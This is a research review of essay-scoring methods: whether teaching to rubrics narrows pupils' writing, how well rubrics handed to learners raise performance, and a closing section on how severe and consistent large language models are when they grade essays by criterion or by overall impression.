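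Comparative judgment has two other limitations for schools. A pupil's result depends on which other essays are in the set, and the pupil learns nothing about which qualities to improve. Benchmark rating solves the first problem by comparing every essay with the same few sample texts. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, randomly assigned 36 untrained undergraduates to rate persuasive letters by Dutch primary pupils holistically, with a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items, or with a benchmark scale of five sample texts. Benchmark ratings depended less on the rater and the task than holistic or checklist ratings did. The same sample texts also worked for other topics in the same genre. For a school with untrained raters, benchmark rating looks more practical than making dozens of comparisons per essay.

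### Tests against an outside measure

Bouwer and colleagues also found that benchmark ratings converged with holistic and checklist scores. Scores from Humphry and Heldsinger's new rubric agreed closely with those from comparative judgment, in which 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs. These results suggest that the methods measure much the same thing. They can't show which method is more valid, because every score comes from someone judging the same texts, and the judges could all make the same mistakes.

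Studies that compare scores with an outside measure are much rarer, and the clearest ones are from medicine. In Cunnington and colleagues' study, checklists and global ratings agreed about equally well with scores on a multiple-choice test. In Regehr and colleagues' study, global ratings improved the prediction of surgeons' training level. Both outside measures are imperfect, and neither result is much evidence about essays.

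A good way to compare the two methods for scoring writing would be to randomly assign raters to an analytic or a holistic rubric, have both groups score the same texts, and compare the scores with a measure that favours neither method. Another teacher's overall impression would favour holistic scoring, and a grammar test would favour a rubric with a grammar criterion. Researchers could instead have pupils write directions for a task, such as assembling a toy, and count how many readers complete it. If they also measured the reliability of each set of scores, they could work out whether one method's scores matched readers' success more closely because its raters agreed more or because it measured the right thing.

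## Whether teaching to a rubric narrows writing

A rubric can also change the writing that pupils produce. If linking words earn points, for example, teachers may spend lessons teaching pupils to add them. Construct narrowing occurs when what teachers teach, what pupils write or what a test measures shrinks to the qualities named in the rubric. Critics who say that rubrics cause this usually have four linked steps in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

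| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The rubric and its sample essays reward some features of writing and ignore others | The scoring guides |
| Teachers teach those features more than they otherwise would | Similar teachers under a different rubric, or the same teachers before the rubric arrived |
| Pupils put those features into their essays | Essays coded by people who don't know how each pupil was taught |
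| Scores rise more than writing ability does | A second measure of writing that nobody prepared for |

Most of the research is about the first two steps, but the claim that rubrics do harm depends on the last.

### What the scoring guides reward

George Hillocks, a professor of English at the University of Chicago, studied the writing tests of Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. In *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (2003), he takes most of his examples from a Texas guide for scoring letters about whether every teenager should do a year of unpaid community service. The written criterion requires writers to develop their ideas "clearly, logically, and completely". The guide's model of a "fully elaborated" reason comes from a student who objects that service would interfere with college and work, and who mentions paying $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX.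 Hillocks counted five supporting claims in this passage, three of them unsupported.

One top-scoring essay contradicts itself. The writer says the three-month summer is too short for students to forget what they have learned, then says from personal experience that material is easy to forget over the summer. The guide praises the essay's "convincing evidence".

Hillocks picked these examples to make a case, and he holds teenagers to a demanding standard of argument. But anyone can read the essays and check, so there is good reason to believe that students could get the highest score in Texas with very little evidence or logic. The written criterion is reasonable, so the fault is mostly in the sample essays. Holistic and analytic rubrics both rely on sample essays, so either kind could lower the standard this way.

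In a later review, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, Hillocks (2006) reports that the vast majority of the teachers he interviewed also used the models from the scoring guides to teach writing.

### What teachers say they teach

Hillocks interviewed over 60 teachers and over 20 administrators or supervisors in each state, across six districts. Many of them described teaching the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs with one theme each, and a conclusion. One third-grade teacher had pupils use "first", "next" and "last" to make sure they wrote the three middle paragraphs, and said "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" The staff at one elementary school had considered starting in kindergarten, by teaching children to say they had three reasons for something.

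| State | Writing test | Share who described teaching a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 40 minutes on a topic, with no information supplied | 72% |
| Texas | Most of a school day on a topic, with no information supplied | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | Portfolio of pieces on topics the pupils choose, written over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied with the test | 5% |

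In a 2006 review of Hillocks's book *The Testing Trap* for the language-testing newsletter *Shiken*, Tim Newfields complained that it reports percentages without sample sizes and leaves readers with "nothing but rhetoric and anecdotes". This criticism is fair. Even Hillocks's later figures don't quite fit together. He gives the total as more than 350 people, but over 80 in each of five states would make more than 400. Still, with about 60 teachers per state, chance could not plausibly produce a gap between 72 and 5 percent.

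The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Some districts had made teaching the formula a policy, so the interviews provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Teachers in Illinois and Texas may also have liked the five-paragraph essay before the tests existed. Of the Texas teachers, 61 percent thought the test supported a desirable writing programme and 24 percent thought it didn't. Hillocks takes this as a sign that teachers had adopted the state's low standard, but they would have answered the same way if the state had adopted a standard they already held.

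*What Teachers Say About Different Kinds of Mandated State Writing Tests* (O'Neill, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier study by Murphy that avoids part of this problem because the test changed. When a state replaced an essay test with multiple-choice questions, teachers spent less time on writing and more on grammar and usage. The 2005 paper's own survey compared English teachers in three states in 2001.

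| | California | Georgia | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| State test | Multiple choice, no writing | Persuasive essay in 90 minutes | Portfolio |
| Teachers who replied | 419 | 129 | 63 |
| Said the test strongly influenced their curriculum | 15% | 46% | 76% |
| Assigned persuasive essays more than once | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Assigned short stories more than any other writing | 1% | 0% | 18% |
| Usually wanted the writing the same day | 8% | 23% | 13% |

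The differences match the tests. Georgia's teachers set more persuasive essays and more work to be finished in a day, while some of Kentucky's set mainly short stories, which could go in the portfolio. O'Neill and colleagues point out that Georgia's teachers were also less likely to have had recent training in teaching writing, which could explain some of the difference. Fewer than a third of the teachers contacted in Georgia and Kentucky replied.

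A test that strongly influences teaching doesn't necessarily narrow it. In Kentucky, three-quarters of the teachers felt strongly influenced by a test that required several kinds of writing. Whether a writing test narrows teaching also depends on what it replaces, since even a formulaic essay involves more writing than a punctuation worksheet. O'Neill and colleagues cite several studies, including some by the education researcher Daniel Koretz, in which teachers were likely to have students write more when a state test included writing.

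### Rubric type, stakes and task

None of this shows that analytic rubrics cause the narrowing. According to Hillocks, most state writing scales were holistic. Illinois was an exception. Its analytic rubric included organization, elaboration and mechanics. Texas apparently gave each essay one overall score, since Hillocks describes a 2 as a pass and the top essays as two levels higher. Over half the people he interviewed there still taught a formula. The share was higher in Illinois, which could be because of its analytic rubric or its 40-minute time limit.

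High stakes don't explain the pattern well either. Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, but formulaic teaching was more common in Illinois. Kentucky tied financial rewards and sanctions for schools to its results, and teachers there scored the portfolios with a rubric that named six qualities, including organization and correctness, but few of them taught a formula. So even together, pressure on schools and a list of criteria didn't lead most teachers there to teach the five-paragraph essay.

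The test task fits the pattern better. Illinois and Texas gave students a topic they might know nothing about and no facts to use. Testing officials in Illinois, Oregon and Texas said they couldn't hold students responsible for specific knowledge, so it didn't count in the scoring. Georgia's guide allowed students to support their points with facts "which may or may not be accurate." If a rubric can't reward what a student knows about a topic such as community service, organization and length are among the few things left to reward, and students can produce both by following a formula. In New York, the rubric could require evidence because students had texts to draw on.

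This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few states that differed in many other ways. Texas students had most of a day to write, so a short time limit isn't the whole explanation. To separate the three causes, researchers would need to compare states or schools that differ in only one of them.

### Criteria compliance

Harry Torrance studied how explicit criteria affected learners over 16 in England and Wales, in settings from school sixth forms to workplaces. The full report, *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005), draws on interviews with 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, and on 260 questionnaires returned out of 890 sent. The report gives the return rate as 34 percent, but these figures make it 29 percent.

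Torrance and colleagues found that clear criteria helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Tutors could coach them for examinations, have them redraft assignments, and ask leading questions while observing them at work. But the researchers worried that the more precisely a tutor tells a learner how to meet each requirement, the less the learner has to work out alone. In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) argues that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

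The study is good evidence that tutors used explicit criteria to coach learners through assessments. It is weaker evidence that the learners learned less as a result, because showing that would require a comparison with similar learners who had vaguer criteria, some of whom might have dropped out and learned nothing further. The study also covered qualifications in subjects such as social care and motor vehicle engineering, where "criteria" could mean a list of tasks to demonstrate at work, so it provides little evidence about whether an essay rubric with four general qualities would have the same effect.

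### Whether scores rise faster than ability

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the skill the test is meant to measure. Researchers such as Koretz look for it by comparing gains on the test teachers prepare for with gains on another test of the same subject. Suppose average scores on a state's writing rubric rise by 0.50 standard deviations over three years, while the same schools gain only 0.20 on writing tasks nobody has practised. Some of the 0.50 gain may then come from learning what the rubric rewards.

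Some of the gap may have a duller explanation. Random error increases the spread of scores, so a less reliable test makes the same improvement look smaller when researchers measure it in standard deviations:

observed gain = gain in true scores × √reliability

If pupils' true scores rise by .50 standard deviations, the observed gain is .45 on a test with a reliability of .81 and .35 on one with a reliability of .49, so part of a gap between the gains on two tests could appear without any inflation. The two tests also have to measure the same skill. Pupils who practise persuasive letters may get better at them and no better at stories. That would show narrow teaching, but the scores would be inflated only if the state presented them as measures of writing in general.

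*The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills*, an article published by the educators' association ASCD, includes Hillocks's work in "a solid core of evidence" that high-stakes testing harms reading and writing instruction and student achievement. Hillocks didn't measure these effects. His interviews support the claim about instruction, but they can't show what happened to achievement.

One of Hillocks's own examples shows how easily teaching to a rubric can look like improvement. At Maine West High School near Chicago, ninth-graders spent five or six weeks learning to write arguments with evidence, rebuttals and warrants (general rules that explain why the evidence supports the claim). At the start and end of the year, they wrote about a security problem at a school or a mall, using tables of statistics and statements from people involved. Raters scored the essays blind, using a guide from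 Hillocks that focused on the same parts of an argument. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

Hillocks offers this teaching as an alternative to state tests, and it probably was better. The example he prints uses real evidence, such as a rise in vandalism cases from 17 to 48 while the number of students grew much more slowly. But the teachers taught the features that earned points on the scoring guide, and scores on that guide went up. Critics say the same thing happens with the five-paragraph essay. Most people would call the gain in Hillocks's case learning because they think evidence and rebuttals are worth teaching. The gain doesn't show whether the students also wrote better in other subjects, and some of it may be a year's ordinary growth.

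Essay length may also inflate scores. Texas teachers told Hillocks that elaboration was the most important criterion for passing, and one supervisor admitted encouraging students to write more during the examination, which was illegal. Hillocks cites a 1982 study by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia in which students who were prompted to say more roughly doubled what they had written, so length is easy to coach. Good writers often have more to say, so a correlation between length and scores wouldn't show that raters reward length for its own sake. To test that, researchers would have to change only an essay's length.

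Portfolio scores can be inflated too. O'Neill and colleagues cite Callahan's study of Kentucky teachers, in which schools accepted portfolios despite doubts about the origin of some texts. Using portfolios to avoid the five-paragraph essay doesn't help if a pupil's score partly reflects someone else's writing.

### The case for and against rubrics as such

Several of the best-known criticisms of rubrics are arguments rather than empirical studies. In *Writing to the Rubric*, Mabry (1999) accepted that standardizing writing tests makes scoring more reliable, but argued that standardized writing isn't good writing because good writing requires individual expression. Newkirk (2000) complained in *Education Week* that state testing was pushing teachers towards "prompt-and-rubric teaching" that left out a reader's human response. In 2006, Alfie Kohn in "The Trouble with Rubrics" and Maja Wilson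 in her book *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment* objected that rubrics standardize how teachers read as well as how students write.

These arguments deserve an answer even without data. A rubric that gives no credit for individual voice is a poor match for a school that wants pupils to develop one. But how much pupils' writing changes when teachers use a rubric is a factual question. Mabry's conclusion also depends on what the writing is for, since individual expression matters much more in a memoir than in a set of instructions.

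Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 passages from 27 publications that criticize rubrics. They found that the critics' evidence was rarely direct or strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many critics also assumed that rubrics are only for high-stakes tests or final grades, although teachers often use them to help pupils revise.

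*Revitalising rubrics*, by Campbell and Bokhove, summarises Panadero and Jonsson's more specific replies to these criticisms. Panadero and Jonsson argue that high stakes, rather than rubrics, narrow the curriculum. They also reply to the charge of criteria compliance, saying that studies tend to show the opposite, with students using rubrics to understand expectations, manage their own learning and do better work.

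The first reply is only partly convincing. A teacher under pressure to raise scores still needs to know what raises them, and the rubric and sample essays provide that information. Formulaic teaching was also very common in Illinois when the stakes were low, which weakens this reply. The second reply has a gap too. If researchers measure better work with the same rubric that students were given, both sides would predict an improvement. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, eighth-graders who received rubrics could later name more of the criteria for their essays. This shows that they paid attention to the criteria, but not whether they paid less attention to anything else.

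Panadero and Jonsson are right, though, that the evidence that rubrics harm writing is weak. Critics who make this claim need to support it, and few have tried to measure the harm. But the weak evidence doesn't show that rubrics are harmless.

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), James Popham, a testing specialist at UCLA, supported rubrics but thought that the vast majority were useless for teaching. Some had criteria tied to a single task, such as naming the materials that people had to invent before vacuum bottles could become common, so pupils who learned the criteria learned about vacuum bottles rather than a broader skill. Others described a superior answer in terms so general that they added little to the word "superior", and some were so long that busy teachers wouldn't use them. Popham also blamed teachers who treated one test of a skill as the whole skill.

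Popham recommended three to five criteria that apply to many tasks and that teachers can teach, such as organization, word choice, mechanics and supporting detail. He knew that raters agree more when they have task-specific criteria and detailed rules, but he told rubric writers to put usefulness for teaching ahead of agreement if they had to choose. That is sensible for a classroom rubric, but a state that decides who graduates can't give up agreement so easily.

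Popham's advice would prevent some bad rubrics, but probably not formulaic teaching. The Illinois criteria that Hillocks names were general and teachable, and two of them, organization and mechanics, were also on Popham's list. Campbell and Bokhove pass on similar advice from Susan Brookhart, who prefers "write a compelling thesis" to "write five paragraphs". Her criterion is better, but teachers in Texas still turned a criterion about developing ideas logically into five paragraphs. Sample essays that earn high scores in very different ways might discourage a formula more than better wording would.

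### What would settle the question

There is reasonably good evidence that state writing tests influence what teachers assign and that some tests encourage formulaic essays. The evidence that rubrics themselves cause this is weaker, because a test usually introduces its rubric, task and stakes together, which makes their effects hard to separate. There is almost no evidence here that analytic rubrics narrow writing more than holistic ones do.

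A randomized experiment could directly test whether teaching to a rubric narrows writing. Researchers would randomly assign schools to teach for a year with an analytic rubric, a holistic rubric or their usual materials. All the schools would have the same practice topics and stakes, and both rubric groups would use the same sample essays. At the beginning and end of the year, pupils would write on the kind of task practised in class and on several unfamiliar ones, including one with source texts and one with time to revise. Raters who didn't know which group each pupil was in would score the familiar tasks with both rubrics. They would score the unfamiliar ones by a method that favoured neither rubric, such as counting how many readers could follow a pupil's instructions. Other readers would count how many essays followed the same plan.

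The study would need many schools, because pupils in one school share teachers and tend to write alike. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (pupils per school − 1) × the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools. If that share is 15 percent, 1,000 pupils in 40 schools give about as precise an average score as 217 pupils chosen independently.

If pupils taught with a rubric gained more than the comparison group on the familiar task but not on unfamiliar ones, the extra gain would be specific to the test. If they gained more on both kinds of task, they would have learned something more general about writing, even if many of their essays had five paragraphs. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks were larger with the analytic rubric than with the holistic one, that would give critics evidence against analytic scoring, which they currently lack.

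## What happens when learners are given the rubric

Many teachers hand out the rubric with the assignment so that students can use it while they work. Researchers have tested this practice with comparison groups, so the evidence that rubrics can raise marks is much stronger than the evidence that they narrow writing. It is less clear whether students learn anything they can still use without the rubric.

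### How a rubric could help

A rubric could show students what the teacher expects, help them check their work while they can still change it, and make the teacher's feedback easier to use. For example, the pupil whose essay about starting school at nine included a stray sentence about lunch would know from a line about organization, before writing, that order matters. While drafting, the pupil could look for sentences that don't support the main point and cut the one about lunch. If the teacher then wrote "organization: 2" on the draft, the pupil could look up what a 3 requires.

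All of this depends on students understanding the rubric's words. Jonsson (2014), in *Rubrics as a way of providing transparency in assessment*, describes research by Orsmond and Merry in which students couldn't recognize "a clear and justified conclusion" even after their instructor had described one. He also suggests that students who assess a draft with the rubric come to understand its criteria better, which helps them assess the next draft.

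Knowing the criteria may also help indirectly. *Rubric-referenced self-assessment and self-efficacy for writing* (Andrade, Wang and colleagues, 2009) cites a 2002 study by Cohen and colleagues of five sixth-grade social studies classes. Pupils who knew the criteria for their essays had better group discussions and produced better group work, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that knowing the criteria indirectly affected essay scores.

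### The pooled effects

*Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 23 studies that had a control group. Self-regulated learning means planning, monitoring and reviewing one's own work, and self-efficacy is a student's confidence that they can do a task. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
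|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Improvement in performance since a pre-test | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers therefore prefer an estimate of 0.45 for performance, which assumes moderate publication bias. Assuming severe bias lowers the estimate to 0.33. In their abstract, 0.45 appears with the interval for 0.57. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.45 means that the average student with a rubric does better than about 67 percent of students without one.

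The average effect is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular classroom. Panadero and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.56 and 1.70. About one in six effects would be negative, based on their figures for how much effects vary.

Eleven possible explanations for the differences in performance between groups were tested, including students' gender, the number of sessions with the rubric, and the number of criteria, and none was significantly related to the effect. In an analysis of improvement since a pre-test, secondary students gained 0.99 from rubrics, compared with 0.14 in middle school and 0.03 in primary school. A separate analysis by average age suggested that younger students gained more, but it rested on only two studies. There are too few studies to conclude that age or the number of criteria makes no difference.

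### From handing out a rubric to using it

Heidi Andrade's experiments suggest that students need to do something with the rubric. In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, eighth-graders wrote three essays about a month apart, and those who received rubrics scored higher on only one. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, give the effects as −0.04, 0.25 and 1.00. They report two of Andrade's explanations for the uneven results: the first rubric wasn't written in student-friendly language, and the essays may have required different skills.

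*Role of rubric-referenced self-assessment in learning to write* (2003) added self-assessment to rubric use, again with mixed results. Girls who took part scored higher on a historical fiction essay, but boys did not, and neither scored higher on an essay about literature. The researchers thought the intervention might not have been enough.

Andrade, Du and Wang (2008), in *Putting Rubrics to the Test*, then tried a fuller programme with elementary school pupils. The pupils read a model text, used it to list the qualities of good writing, and went through a written rubric. They then assessed their first drafts by underlining a phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", with a coloured pencil and marking where the draft showed it. If they couldn't find such a place, they wrote themselves a reminder to fix this in the final version. Pupils in the comparison group also listed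 the qualities of good writing and reviewed their drafts, but without the model or the rubric.

The pupils in the programme wrote higher-scoring texts, and Jonsson and colleagues report effects between 0.66 and 0.99. This is good evidence for the whole programme, but it can't show how much the rubric contributed. The model text may have helped on its own. Searching a draft for missing parts may also have helped, and a teacher could organize that with a plain list of questions instead of a rubric.

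### Self-assessment with and without a rubric

Panadero and Romero (2014), in *To rubric or not to rubric*, compared self-assessment with and without a rubric among 218 trainee teachers in Barcelona. The trainees were in four classes with different teachers, and the researchers randomly chose two of the classes to use a rubric. All the students read a 14-page text and had 30 minutes to draw a concept map, a diagram of how its ideas are related. The rubric group had the rubric from the start, with instructions for using it. The other group knew they would assess their maps, but heard the criteria only after the 30 minutes, when the researcher read them aloud. Both groups then scored their own maps and could still improve them.

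| | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 14.63 | 11.69 |
| Strategies reported, out of 12 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Average self-score minus expert score | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Standard deviation of that difference | 2.51 | 2.28 |
| Stress, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 2.94 |

The gap in expert scores is about one and a half standard deviations, far larger than the average in the meta-analysis. The two groups had scored about the same on maps they drew two months earlier, so the rubric group probably wasn't already better at the task. But the rubric group had the criteria in writing throughout, while the other group only heard them when the main work was done. A short written list of criteria handed out at the start might have worked as well as a rubric with levels.

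The students with the rubric also reported using more strategies, such as making a draft or rereading the text. The evidence from the self-regulation questionnaire is weaker. The rubric group scored higher on learning-oriented self-regulation overall, but the change in its scores from start to end did not differ significantly from the other group's. Panadero and Romero count the overall difference as support for the rubric, although it could have existed before the students saw the rubric.

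They also conclude that the rubric made self-assessment more accurate. It reduced the average overestimate from 1.35 points to 0.33, but in that average, a student who is three points too generous cancels out one who is three points too harsh. The typical error in either direction (the square root of the average squared error) was about 2.53 points with the rubric and 2.65 without it, so individual students' self-scores were hardly any closer to the expert's. This study doesn't justify using self-scores as grades.

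### Learning or compliance

The experts scored every map with the rubric that only one group had seen while working. That group's higher scores therefore show that the students used the information in the rubric, but not that they understood the text better or would draw a better map a month later without help.

As with Hillocks's lessons on argument, the gain may still be a real improvement, since a clear hierarchy probably makes a concept map better. To find out whether the gain lasts, researchers would need to have the students draw another map without the rubric.

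The elementary school experiment probably has the same limitation, since its abstract reports effects on "the individual criteria on the rubric". The meta-analysis can't show whether effects shrink on other measures either, because none of its eleven explanations was whether raters scored the work with the students' own rubric. In the vast majority of its studies, students received the rubric before doing the task, so the pooled effect is mainly evidence about work done with a rubric's help. Panadero and colleagues call for research on long-term effects and on transfer to other subjects.

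Complying with a rubric can also be harder than critics assume. Jonsson and colleagues describe a study by Bohlin in which fourth-graders learned to use a rubric for science answers. The criteria were science words, details, all the required parts, and an answer that made sense. Raters scored the answers on these same criteria, yet the pupils did no better than the control group, with effects of −0.07 and −0.05. When asked whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals, for example, a pupil could know that details earn points without knowing any details to include.

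### What successful lessons have in common

According to Jonsson's 2014 article, earlier reviews found that rubrics typically had no effect, or a small or partial one, when students received little or no training in using them. His study looked at how students in three professional courses viewed and used rubrics, but did not measure how much they learned. In one course, a teacher spent about an hour explaining a rubric for house inspections to future estate agents, using real examples of good reasoning. Jonsson found that students appreciated the rubrics, and some used the criteria to check their work without being told to.

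In a 2025 review, Jonsson and colleagues looked for what separates successful lessons from unsuccessful ones. They took the 15 strongest studies of performance from the meta-analysis and called a study successful if all its effects were above the median of 0.41. In the successful studies, teachers usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students also produced a piece of work, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it.

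This is sensible advice, but the review's coding supports it only weakly. Five of the seven successful studies clearly included all these steps, but so did three of the six unsuccessful ones. With so few studies, the difference could easily be chance. Jonsson and colleagues attribute the three exceptions to other problems. Two of the rubrics, including Bohlin's, gave no help with the science content, and the third was hard for primary pupils to understand. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after seeing the results, and they recommend treating their findings as hypotheses.

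Andrade or Panadero also co-wrote four of the seven successful studies. Both are specialists in self-assessment, so a teacher who follows the same steps with less preparation may see smaller gains.

The meta-analysis also reports that every study combined the rubric with self-assessment or peer assessment, but the review's 2025 coding lists three of those studies as using neither. If the later coding is right, researchers could make at least a rough comparison between rubrics with and without these activities.

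### Which kind of rubric learners should have

Hardly any studies have compared analytic and holistic rubrics when students use them. The closest experiment covered here is *College Students' Use of a Writing Rubric*, in which 56 students assessed drafts of a five-page paper with a long rubric, a short rubric or an open-ended tool. The groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their final papers or in their confidence in their writing, but students with the long rubric reported more productive self-assessment than those with the open-ended tool. With fewer than 20 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect on quality, of about 0.9 standard deviations. It also isn't a true test of holistic scoring, because a short rubric can still list separate criteria.

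An analytic rubric is more useful for revision than a holistic one because a student can check a draft against each criterion. A holistic description such as "a clear position with specific support" gives the student less to look for. Students may need only the separate criteria, though, and not a score on each one. Small differences between those scores may be mostly error, as they often are when trained raters give them.

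Other tools may work as well as rubrics. Panadero, Alonso-Tapia and Reche (2013), in *Rubrics vs. self-assessment scripts effect on self-regulation, performance and self-efficacy*, compared rubrics with scripts, which are lists of questions that guide students through a task. They found no significant effects on trainee teachers' performance or self-efficacy, although the trainees preferred rubrics. In *The impact of rubrics and scripts on self-regulation, self-efficacy and performance*, which used group problem-solving tasks, students with very high previous achievement benefited most from the rubric, while those with intermediate or high achievement benefited most from the script. Teachers therefore can't assume that a rubric will help struggling students.

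### Stress and narrower goals

Students often say rubrics make them less anxious. Andrade and Du (2005), in *Student Perspectives on Rubric-Referenced Assessment*, heard this from 14 undergraduates in focus groups, who also said rubrics helped them focus and get better grades. Yet Panadero and Romero's rubric group reported more stress than the other group and finished with higher scores on a scale of thoughts and actions that get in the way of learning, such as "I am getting nervous. I don't know how to do it".

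Panadero and Romero suggest that time pressure was the cause, because students had only an hour for an unfamiliar tool and a task that counted towards their grade. In two earlier semester-long studies, rubrics had reduced such thoughts and actions more than the alternatives did. This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differed in other ways. A teacher can reduce the risk by introducing a rubric on work that doesn't count towards the grade.

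Effects on confidence also vary. In a study of 268 elementary and middle school pupils by Andrade, Wang and colleagues, self-efficacy rose during the writing task whether or not pupils used a rubric, but it rose more among girls who used one than among girls who did not.

Andrade and Du's focus groups also give some support to the worry about criteria compliance. Most students did not read the whole rubric, and some seemed to see it as a way to satisfy a particular teacher rather than as a description of good work in the subject. A sample of fourteen students is too small to show how common this attitude is. But the attitude would limit what students learn from a rubric, even if their marks went up, because they would have little reason to apply the same criteria for the next teacher.

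## AI graders scoring by criterion and by overall impression

If AI graders behave like human raters, a halo effect will make a model's scores on different criteria more alike than the qualities they measure. Two models may also rank essays equally well even though one marks much more harshly, and a correlation won't show that difference. A model may even give an essay the same wrong score every time. Several studies from 2026 test these predictions, mostly on models that already have newer versions.

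### Severity that correlations hide

The most thorough test comes from Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint from August that has not been through peer review. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high school examination, which has five criteria worth 200 points each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay. Each model scored each essay at least three times, for 2,377 essays in all. These are the results for the Brazilian essays:

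| Model | Released | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | −40 | .53 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | −55 | .49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −56 | .51 |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | −63 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | −101 | .51 |
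| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | −127 | .55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −137 | .52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | −189 | .53 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate about equally well with the human scores, but Sonnet gives the same essays 219 points less on average. That is about 44 points on each criterion, more than one full level of the rubric. (Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, which make Claude, Llama and Qwen, have all released newer models since.)

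The human scores for these essays come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, with no record of who marked each one, so they are a poor standard for judging whether eleven of the twelve models are too harsh. The 219-point gap is between models, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

The English essays allow a better comparison with human raters. The two trained raters for each set of essays differed in average score by 1 percent of the scale or less, while the models differed by 15 to 33 percent. Some of that gap is expected when comparing 11 models with two raters, but the standard deviation of the models' average scores was still 8 to 15 times that of the raters'. All 11 models were harsher than the raters on all four sets.

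But these raters, unlike the models, had trained to a common standard. People given a rubric without training in it, such as the raters in Rezaei and Lovorn's study, may be a fairer comparison.

Severity also depended on the rubric. When the models gave some of the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five criterion scores, their severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some models becoming harsher and others more lenient. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed which models were harshest, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. A school therefore can't measure a model's severity with one rubric and apply the same correction to scores from another rubric.

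### Why repeated calls don't correct a score

A model's score for an essay has roughly four parts: the essay's quality, the model's general severity, its bias on that particular essay, and random variation between calls. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the random variation, because the other three parts are the same in every call.

In Sunkavalli's data, the random error in a score is typically about 43 points out of 1,000. Averaging three calls reduces it to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score would still be about 189 points below the human reference after a million calls.

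Much of the random variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the usual setting of 0.7, each model needed only one or two calls to reach a dependability of at least .80 with itself. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed 38 to 100 percent of the variation, depending on the model, but changed no model's average severity by more than 9 points, so a model can become perfectly consistent and remain about as harsh.

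The variance components for the Brazilian essays show how much repeated calls leave untouched:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Topic | 3.5% |
| Grader | 16.7% |
| Grader by essay | 14.3% |
| Grader by topic | 1.0% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

The grader component measures how much the models differ in severity. The grader-by-essay component measures how much they disagree about which essays are better, which adjusting for severity can't fix. The essay component includes how well the topic happened to suit each writer, so it overstates how much the scores reveal about general writing ability.

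These components also give the dependability of a score under different designs, for essays on one topic:

| Design | Dependability |
|---|---|
| One model, one call | .59 |
| One model, three calls | .62 |
| One model, unlimited calls | .64 |
| Three models, one call each | .81 |

Three calls to different models look far better on these coefficients than three calls to the same model, just as a second essay usually helps more than a second reading of the first. But the coefficients only measure how well a score matches the average across all comparable models. If most models score essays too low, or score the same kind of bad essay too high, the average contains that error too.

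Correcting a model's scores requires information from outside the model, such as a sample of essays that people have marked. Sunkavalli tested this by calculating each model's average difference from the human scores and subtracting it from the model's scores. With 100 sample essays, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and with ten it fell to 167. Most of the error therefore wasn't a simple difference in severity, although some of the remaining error must be noise in the human scores.

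The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, 56 percent of all the essays would pass by the human score but fail by Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's severity with 100 sample essays reduced this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed by its score and failed by the human one, so about one decision in four was still wrong by the human standard.

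Subtracting the same number from every score also won't help if a model is harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The models were harsher on good essays in two of the four English sets, and relatively harsher on weak essays in another.

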